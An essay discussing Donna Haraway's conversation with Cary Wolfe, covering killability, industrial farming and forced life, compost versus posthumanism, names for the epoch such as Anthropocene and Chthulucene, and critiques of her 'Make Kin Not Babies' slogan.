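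But the rats have a history too. Ships carried them to the island, and elsewhere the same animals may not threaten any rare birds. So history cannot explain why the rats are killed but the people are not.

Haraway could say that people are able to change their conduct when others object. That would suit her emphasis on response, but she has argued for years that animals respond too. Or she could say that human beings owe one another a protection they do not owe to rats. Most people believe this, and it is defensible, but it draws a line between those who may be killed and those who may not, which her rule was meant to replace. Lori Gruen raised the same difficulty earlier when, as Castelló reports, she observed that Haraway would not defend the pig roast at a department's annual feast, a case from *When Species Meet*, if the body on the table were human.

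A defender might answer that Haraway forbids treating any death as if it didn't matter, but never said that all deaths matter equally. That makes her consistent, but people on the island need to know how much a death matters, and they can't work that out from her rule.

### Industrial farming and forced life

The dogs in the 2003 manifesto have names, trainers and often pedigrees. *After Species Meet*, a 2010 review in the journal *Humanimalia*, reports that the manifesto puzzled some readers because it "seemed to offer rather little in the cause of animal liberation". The review adds that Haraway's focus on working dogs in some ways seemed to sentimentalise human relations with animals, by favouring one of the closest bonds, and to play down the most urgent political problems. The complaint is fair, because we can learn little about the life of a broiler chicken raised for meat from a dog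 that enjoys agility training.

Haraway tells Wolfe that she has since changed her mind about industrial farming and about comparing it to a holocaust (pp. 229–232). In 2003 she resisted the comparison because she thought each atrocity needed its own language. She still resisted it in 2008, when she discussed two books by the South African novelist J. M. Coetzee. Elizabeth Costello, the lecturer in *The Lives of Animals*, equates eating meat with the Holocaust. Haraway complained that "actually existing animals do not seem present" to Costello, and preferred David Lurie in *Disgrace*, who helps a vet put down unwanted dogs. At the end of the novel, Lurie brings in a dog he has grown attached to, although he could have put off its death, and stays with it.

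Haraway's own language was already less restrained than her argument. A few pages after criticising Costello in *When Species Meet*, she refers to "the death camps of industrial agribusiness" (p. 84), and she accepts the word "exterminism" for modern violence against animals. By 2014 she was more willing to defend such language. Milroy and O’Reilly cite her view that the present is a time of extinctions and of "human and nonhuman genocides" (p. 231).

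She also speaks of forced life. A poultry company has to make billions of birds live before it can kill them, and it controls their breeding, their growth and every hour of their short lives. Foucault's phrase "make live" describes this better than it describes most human institutions. Critics of meat usually concentrate on slaughter, but the company does much of the harm before the birds reach the slaughterhouse.

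The idea of forced life also weakens Haraway's 2008 objection that veganism would make breeds disappear. If the industry wrongs animals by bringing them into such lives, the loss of breeds that exist only for the industry is not much of an argument against veganism. The objection still holds for animals like the Navajo-Churro sheep, a hardy breed she describes in *When Species Meet*. US government agents shot these sheep in front of the Navajo families who kept them, and some Navajo communities are now rebuilding the flocks.

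### Cayenne's capsule

Haraway's most personal example of biopolitics is a capsule she gave to her dog Cayenne (pp. 256–259). The ageing dog had become incontinent, which is common in spayed females because they lack oestrogen. She was prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen.

From the 1940s, doctors gave DES to pregnant women, believing it prevented miscarriage, until researchers linked it in 1971 to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters. Farmers used it to fatten poultry and cattle, and the US government did not end its use in cattle until 1979. Anyone who gives a dog DES is therefore using a drug that women's health campaigners and meat producers already knew well.

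Haraway had told the story in "Awash in Urine", a 2012 essay that became a chapter of *Staying with the Trouble*. Ravindranathan calls the chapter as dirty an engagement with biopolitics as they come, but mistakenly says that the drug came from the urine of pregnant mares. That describes Premarin, another oestrogen, which doctors prescribed to millions of women at menopause. Premarin also involves farming and forced life, because its producers keep mares pregnant for their urine and the foals are largely a by-product.

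Nobody in the story is simply a villain or a victim. Responsible American owners sterilise their pets, and sterilisation may well have caused the complaint that the capsule treats. Haraway was treating an animal she loved with a drug that doctors had stopped giving to pregnant women because of the harm it did. Ravindranathan notes that Haraway describes all this without gloom. Haraway concludes that she has a duty to know where the capsule came from and whom it has hurt.

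### Whether Wolfe and Haraway really met

Ravindranathan thought the two speakers had flourished together in the conversation, but also wondered "whether anything had really been said". Haraway had written about mortality and bodies for decades with hardly any use for the word "biopolitics". When Wolfe presses it on her, she replies that the whole framework grew out of a colonial "misunderstanding" (pp. 248–249). Governments set out to exclude, sterilise, transport or exterminate living things as if they were separate units, which she thinks they have never been. Ravindranathan concludes that Wolfe criticises a world he takes to exist, while Haraway tries to bring about a better one by describing it.

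Mudde is warmer, writing that the conversation "lights up the book in unexpected ways", and credits Wolfe's introduction with showing that Haraway was doing biopolitical thought well before it had a name. This overstates how early she was, since she was already arguing with Foucault in the cyborg essay in 1985. But that argument supports Mudde's larger point, because it shows that biopolitics was already part of Haraway's work before Wolfe discussed it.

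Meat is a harder test of Haraway's curiosity about animals. Ravindranathan thinks Wolfe is implicitly asking throughout what that curiosity would mean in a slaughterhouse instead of a home, and suggests that another day of talk and more Scotch might have brought her into his movement against factory farming. This understates what Haraway did say. She told Wolfe that she had changed her mind about industrial farming, and her idea of forced life applies his kind of analysis to the animals he cares most about.

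It did not persuade her to accept his movement's usual conclusion. Castelló cites the anthropologist Sarah Franklin's interview with Haraway in August 2016, two years after the talks, as evidence that Haraway still denied that a feminist has to be a vegan. She and Wolfe had come to agree about the factory farm, but not about the pig at the department's feast.

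## Compost, posthumanism and the Chthulucene

### Why compost

Wolfe is a leading advocate of posthumanism, by which he means thought that stops treating the human as separate from and superior to animals and machines. "The posthuman," by contrast, usually means a being that has left the human body behind, for instance by moving its mind onto a computer. In *What Is Posthumanism?* (2010), Wolfe calls the ambition to leave the body behind an intensified humanism, because it assumes that the real person is a mind the body merely contains. In their conversation, Haraway and Wolfe both call the posthuman absurd (p. 261).

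Haraway still describes herself as in "alliance and disalliance" with posthumanism (pp. 261–262). She agrees with most of what Wolfe does under that name but dislikes the name. In a 2006 interview with the sociologist Nicholas Gane, she complained that enthusiasts for technological enhancement took the word over too easily, and "post" does seem to suggest a next stage. In *When Species Meet* she gave another reason, that there was still urgent work to do for people who have to live with the troubled categories "woman" and "human". People long denied full human standing have little reason to celebrate the end of the human.

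Her alternative is compost, a word she credits to her partner, Rusten Hogness. She also puns on "human" and "humus", the dark part of soil that decay produces, whose Latin roots are probably related, and she renames the humanities the "humusities". Goodeve (2017), in *Donna Haraway with Thyrza Nichols Goodeve*, heads an interview with Haraway's line "I am a compostist, not a posthumanist". In a compost heap, worms, fungi and bacteria live on the remains of other creatures and then become food themselves, and none of them controls the heap. People take part too, as eaters and eventually as food, whereas ideas of the posthuman often involve a plan to escape death.

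*Telling Tales in Troubled Times*, a review of Haraway's *Staying with the Trouble*, criticizes her for merging two distinct notions by writing "posthuman(ism)" as a single term. This is a fair criticism of her slogan "We are compost, not posthuman," which is a good reply to someone who wants to upload a mind but hardly applies to Wolfe, who doesn't want to. In the conversation with Wolfe, she does distinguish the two notions, and her remaining difference with him is mainly about vocabulary. Vocabulary matters more to Haraway than to most people because she thinks words and things cannot be separated.

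### Organisms as ecosystems

The pun rests on a biological claim, that an organism is an ecosystem rather than a bounded individual (pp. 249–250). Two creatures that Haraway discussed with Goodeve make the claim easier to judge.

*Mixotricha paradoxa* lives in the gut of an Australian termite. Under an ordinary microscope it looks like a single cell swimming with tiny hairs. An electron microscope reveals five kinds of organism living as one, and most of the "hairs" are bacteria. The Hawaiian bobtail squid hunts at night with glowing bacteria in a pouch on its underside. Their light hides the squid from prey below, which might otherwise see its dark shape against the moonlit water. The squid also needs the bacteria to finish building the pouch.

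*Mixotricha* is a stronger case than the bobtail squid. It is hard to say what *Mixotricha* would be without its partners. A bobtail squid hatches without its bacteria and picks them up from the sea. Squid that biologists have raised in the laboratory without the bacteria lack a working light organ, but they are still squid. Biologists also disagree about whether a host and its microbes evolve as a unit, since many hosts acquire their microbes anew in each generation. The squid supports Haraway's statement to Goodeve that there is no individual "in the old sense", if the old sense is a self-sufficient being, but not her stronger statement to Logic that there are no units with relations between them, only relations.

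Goodeve also quotes a passage from *When Species Meet* in which Haraway delights in the idea that only about 10 percent of the cells in her body are human. That figure was common at the time but is now out of date. In 2016 the biologists Ron Sender, Shai Fuchs and Ron Milo estimated that a human body contains roughly as many bacterial cells as human ones. Haraway's argument doesn't need the larger ratio, because it depends on what the bacteria do.

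In *Cthulhu plays no role for me* (Viewpoint Magazine, 2017), Sophie Lewis, a feminist writer and geographer, asks what follows from the biology. Her essay reviews *Staying with the Trouble*, not the book with Wolfe. If everyone already shares flesh, Lewis asks, what is the political purpose of encouraging more of it? Biology can show that nobody lives alone, but people still have to decide which ties to strengthen and which to cut. A tapeworm and its host are closely entangled, for example, but the host would be better off without the tapeworm.

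### Names for an epoch

In *Tentacular Thinking*, a chapter of *Staying with the Trouble*, Haraway (2016) connects this biology with what we call the present era. She argues that if biologists can no longer rely on the idea of separate organisms plus their environments, and people can no longer picture history as purely human, then "Anthropocene" is the wrong name for the time in which they learn this.

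The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer proposed the name "Anthropocene" in 2000, from the Greek for "human" and "new". Haraway's main objection in the conversation is that the damage was not an act of the species, a point she had already made when Wolfe asked about culling humans (pp. 237–238). She told Logic that her scientist friends understand her historical argument and agree with much of it, yet still think of the damage as something human beings can't stop doing. Anyone who thinks that has little reason to ask who caused the damage or how to make them stop.

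Jenny Turner's *Life with Ms Cayenne Pepper* (London Review of Books, 2017) traces the name "Capitalocene" to Jason Moore and Andreas Malm, and to a complaint on the left that "Anthropocene" implies that humans in general are responsible for what certain classes mostly did. Haraway prefers "Capitalocene", but she wants it to start well before the steam engine, with long-distance trade and the plantation. Planters cleared a varied landscape, then brought in a crop from one part of the world and enslaved workers from another to grow it for export. In *Donna Haraway on Staying with the Trouble* (2019), a For the Wild podcast interview, she points out that captives so far from home had no kin nearby to run to. She regards the plantation as the model for industrial capitalism, and she and the anthropologist Anna Tsing have also called this history the "Plantationocene". She tells Wolfe that the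 players in the Capitalocene include plants, animals, microbes and layers of technology (p. 240). Sugar cane and the diseases that travelled with the ships are examples.

McKenzie Wark, a media theorist who reviewed *Manifestly Haraway* for Public Seminar in 2016, hesitates over "Capitalocene" because abolishing capitalism tomorrow would not by itself solve anything, since the carbon dioxide would still be in the air. That is a good reason not to rely on a single name, and Haraway agrees: "I don't have to choose one term."

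In 2014 Haraway hoped that geologists would officially adopt "Anthropocene". She wished they had picked another word, but it was theirs, and she expected to keep using it alongside names that describe the trouble better (pp. 242–243). In *Tentacular Thinking* she is harsher, writing that such a time "must not be named the Anthropocene". By 2019 she had softened again, telling Logic that the name had brought artists, scientists and activists together. Her opinion of the word hardly changes over these years, but she varies in how far she will tolerate it for the sake of the people who use it.

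In a statement of 20 March 2024, the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS 2024) approved a vote by its specialists on the most recent period of earth history to reject an Anthropocene Epoch as a formal unit of geological time. IBB-CSIC (2024) gives the result as twelve against, four in favour and two abstentions, with 60 percent needed to pass. Members of the working group behind the proposal alleged procedural irregularities, according to the University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision*, but the union let the vote stand. Officially, the present still belongs to the Holocene, which began 11,700 years ago. The IUGS statement acknowledges that people will keep using "Anthropocene" informally, so Haraway's objections to the word remain relevant.

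The proposal to make the Anthropocene an official epoch failed. Haraway had hoped it would succeed, even though its start date conflicted with her own account. It placed the start of the epoch in the early 1950s, at a layer in the top few centimetres of mud in Crawford Lake, Canada, that contains fallout from nuclear tests. Opponents objected that people had been transforming the planet for far longer, and Haraway herself traces the trouble to the first sugar plantations, centuries before the proposed date.

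### The Chthulucene

Haraway develops "Chthulucene", her own name for the present, in a prepared text at the end of the conversation (pp. 294–296). The word combines *chthonic*, meaning of the earth, with *kainos*, Greek for "new", which also supplies the ending of "Holocene". Haraway also uses the name to honour a spider, *Pimoa cthulhu*, which lives under stumps in the Californian redwood forests. The zoologist named the spider after Cthulhu, the tentacled monster in the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft, whose fiction is full of racial disgust. Haraway moved an "h" to point back to the Greek, and insists that the monster has nothing to do with her idea.

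Lewis finds this ridiculous in a writer who claims that words and things cannot be separated. Few readers will notice the "h", and a name keeps its associations even if the author disowns them. By Haraway's own standards Lewis is right, and Haraway later came close to agreeing. She told For the Wild that she had never read Lovecraft but that his monster must have been in her head, and that she had made a mistake in not basing the name more plainly on "chthonic".

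The Chthulucene has no starting date. Haraway describes it as a thick, lumpy "now" that is "ancient and not" (p. 294). Geologists mark the start of an epoch by a layer with older rock below it and younger rock above, whereas her "now" includes creatures not yet born and the dead, whose remains and histories still affect the present. She told For the Wild that she offered the name "not instead of but also", because the processes it covers go on before, during and after capitalism. Bacteria, for example, have been recycling dead matter for billions of years and will continue to do so whatever happens to capitalism. "Chthulucene" is a poor rival to "Anthropocene", since it gives neither a cause nor a date for the damage, but it covers what the other names leave out.

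The earth powers in the text are these processes. Haraway gives them the many names and limbs of old earth deities such as the Gorgons, and calls them "ongoing, unfinished, dreadful powers" (p. 288). She uses the plural deliberately, and her negative way, the practice of refusing any final name, keeps the powers from merging into a single Mother Earth who looks after her children. In the interview with Goodeve, she describes them as "finite complex material systems, which can break down". They are not people, but she says storytellers may give them faces as long as nobody forgets that the faces are part of the story.

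Haraway uses "double death", a phrase from the ethnographer Deborah Bird Rose, for what happens when they do break down. An ordinary death leaves something for others. Pacific salmon die after spawning, and their bodies feed the stream in which their young will hatch. If a dam ends the salmon run, the fish die and the stream also loses the young and the food. Haraway tells Wolfe that "cutting the tissue of ongoing-ness is the problem" (p. 232), not death itself. This standard is more precise than her rule against making beings killable. It gives a reason to treat the loss of a species as worse than the deaths of its members, although it offers little guidance on how an individual animal ought to die.

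In the closing text, the Anthropocene could end in double death on such a scale that little remains to start again from. Or enough people could join in the living and dying that was going on all along, and repair places where many kinds of creature can survive. They would have to do this "without always seeking to cut and bind everything in our way" (p. 295). Haraway doesn't predict which will happen, but she rejects two comforting ideas, that some technical rescue will make up for the losses and that everything is already lost.

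### Whether an ethics can become a politics

Wark likes the Chthulucene as an ethics but asks whether "an ethics of partial relations" can "scale up to a politics". A woman and her dog can learn to respond to each other through years of training, but nobody can do this with the atmosphere or an oil company. Wark suspects that politics may also need an opponent, and proposes the "Carbon Liberation Front", Wark's name for everything that is moving carbon out of the ground and into the air and oceans. The review also observes that Haraway tends to write lovingly about particular creatures and angrily about abstractions, so the larger system gets less attention when she writes about a dog. Wark proposes combining an ethics of the Chthulucene with a politics of the Capitalocene, while cooperating with scientists who say "Anthropocene".

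Haraway gives a contrasting political example from California, which was in a severe drought in May 2014 (pp. 285–289). She describes people there who disagree about climate change, including some who reject the idea altogether, but still work together on water. They all need it, and they can plan how to share it without first agreeing on why there is less of it. Haraway calls this cosmopolitics, Isabelle Stengers's term for politics among people who do not agree even on what the world contains. The aim is a "common-enough world" (p. 288). Haraway takes the same approach when she uses a "good-enough idiom" with scientists who dislike her theories.

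This answers part of Wark's question. The participants have a partial relation in Haraway's sense, and it extends well beyond friends and neighbours because a river basin can cover several counties. A campaign that first required agreement about the climate would have lost many of the people whose pumps and ditches mattered.

But the people in the room depend on one another, because a farmer who overpumps lowers the water in the neighbours' wells and they can do the same in return. A company that sells coal does not depend in this way on a family whose island is flooding. Some of those affected may not be in the room. Haraway told For the Wild that migrant farmworkers in California's Central Valley drink polluted water while the clean water goes to crops for export. Growers and environmentalists could reach a friendly agreement without changing this. In September 2014, four months after the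 talks, California passed its first statewide groundwater law. It left room for the local cooperation Haraway admires, but required local agencies to draw up plans to stop overpumping and let the state step in if they failed.

Haraway acknowledges that politics involves opponents. Lewis was relieved to hear Haraway say, in Fabrizio Terranova's documentary about her, that "we do have to be for some worlds and against others". Haraway told For the Wild that Monsanto's corporate capitalism is an enemy, though the people who work there need not be. The water example does not explain what to do when the other side has no need to cooperate. On that point, Wark's proposal to add a politics of the Capitalocene is an improvement Haraway could accept.

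### "Make Kin Not Babies"

Haraway gives one direct instruction, the slogan "Make Kin Not Babies!" (pp. 224, 296). By kin she means any beings with lasting obligations to one another, whether or not they are related by birth. Wark would rather say "make kith, not kin", since "kith" covers friends and neighbours and is less tied to family. But Haraway told For the Wild that kinship is reciprocal and not optional: "If you have a dog, a dog has you." That is a reason to keep the stronger word, since people can drop a friend more easily than a relative.

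The second half of the slogan caused the dispute. In *Staying with the Trouble*, Haraway hopes that in a couple of centuries the human population might again be two or three billion, against a projection of eleven billion for 2100. Lewis reviewed the book in Viewpoint Magazine in May 2017. Lewis credits Haraway with leading her to read Marx, and says the review was painful to write. In Lewis's view, Haraway had turned to a "misanthropic populationism" and now wanted fewer human beings more than she wanted to smash capitalism. Lewis asks how anyone could reduce the population by eight billion without coercion, or even genocide. The only answer Lewis finds is a fable about a small community in West Virginia whose members choose to have few children.

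The human population could fall from eleven billion to two or three billion without anybody dying early. If women everywhere had 1.5 children on average, each generation would be a little under three-quarters the size of the last, and the fall would take four or five generations. *The Camille Stories*, the fable Lewis means, covers five generations. Haraway had also ruled out coercion in a note that Lewis quotes, calling it "wrong at every imaginable level".

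Lewis's argument is stronger on what population targets have done in practice. During India's Emergency of 1975–77, officials who had to meet sterilisation quotas withheld wages, rations and land from people who refused the operation. Haraway knows this history, and acknowledges that many people she loves hear racism and imperialism in "Not Babies". The New Inquiry's *Make Kin, Not Borders*, a second critique from the left, uses the same admission against her. Since Haraway expects to be heard that way, she needs to say who would reduce the population and how, and the 2016 book does not say enough about this.

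Haraway's reply begins with *Making Kin Not Population* (2018), a book she edited with the sociologist Adele Clarke. Its title replaces "babies" in her slogan with "population". Her chapter, on "reproducing multispecies justice", appears next to Michelle Murphy's "Against Population". In *Staying with the Trouble* she had thanked Murphy for resisting her arguments and added, "I still think they are necessary." Putting a critic's chapter beside her own suggests that she wanted the argument to continue.

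Haraway's fullest answer comes in the For the Wild interview, where she does not mention Lewis. She says that only the pregnant woman can decide about a pregnancy, and that others must trust her even if they think she is wrong. Haraway wants a "pro-child" and "non-natalist" world, one that cares well for children without pressing anyone to have them, and she denies that this is "anti-natalist". She blames the rich for using up the planet's resources, and notes that most of the world's poor no longer have large families. But she considers it "a kind of denialism" to refuse to discuss human numbers at all.

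She also suggests practical ways to support making kin, including public festivals for adoption, mortgages and housing for households that are not couples, and formal ties between immigrant and resident families lasting at least two generations. She wants tax rules to support these arrangements so that they don't depend on goodwill. These are only sketches, but they are closer to a politics in Wark's sense than anything in the Chthulucene text because they would change institutions as well as individual conduct.

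The interview refutes the charge that Haraway gave up anticapitalism for population control. In it she attacks agribusiness, says she does not disavow her Marxist feminism, and leaves every decision about having a child to the woman concerned. The interview also makes the figure of two or three billion harder to understand. If women choose to have more children than Haraway hopes, she has to give up the figure, so it can only be a wish. Her sense of urgency has also dated. She told For the Wild that growth to about 11.2 billion by the end of the century was almost impossible to avoid, but in 2024 the United Nations projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, followed by a slow decline.

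Feminists continued to argue about the 2018 book. In *Critical engagements on Making Kin not Population* (2022), a review written as letters, Appleton and Glabau object that the book misses much of what feminists in the Global South have said about reproduction. Most population programmes operated in those feminists' countries, so their response to Haraway's case for talking about population numbers matters more than Lewis's.
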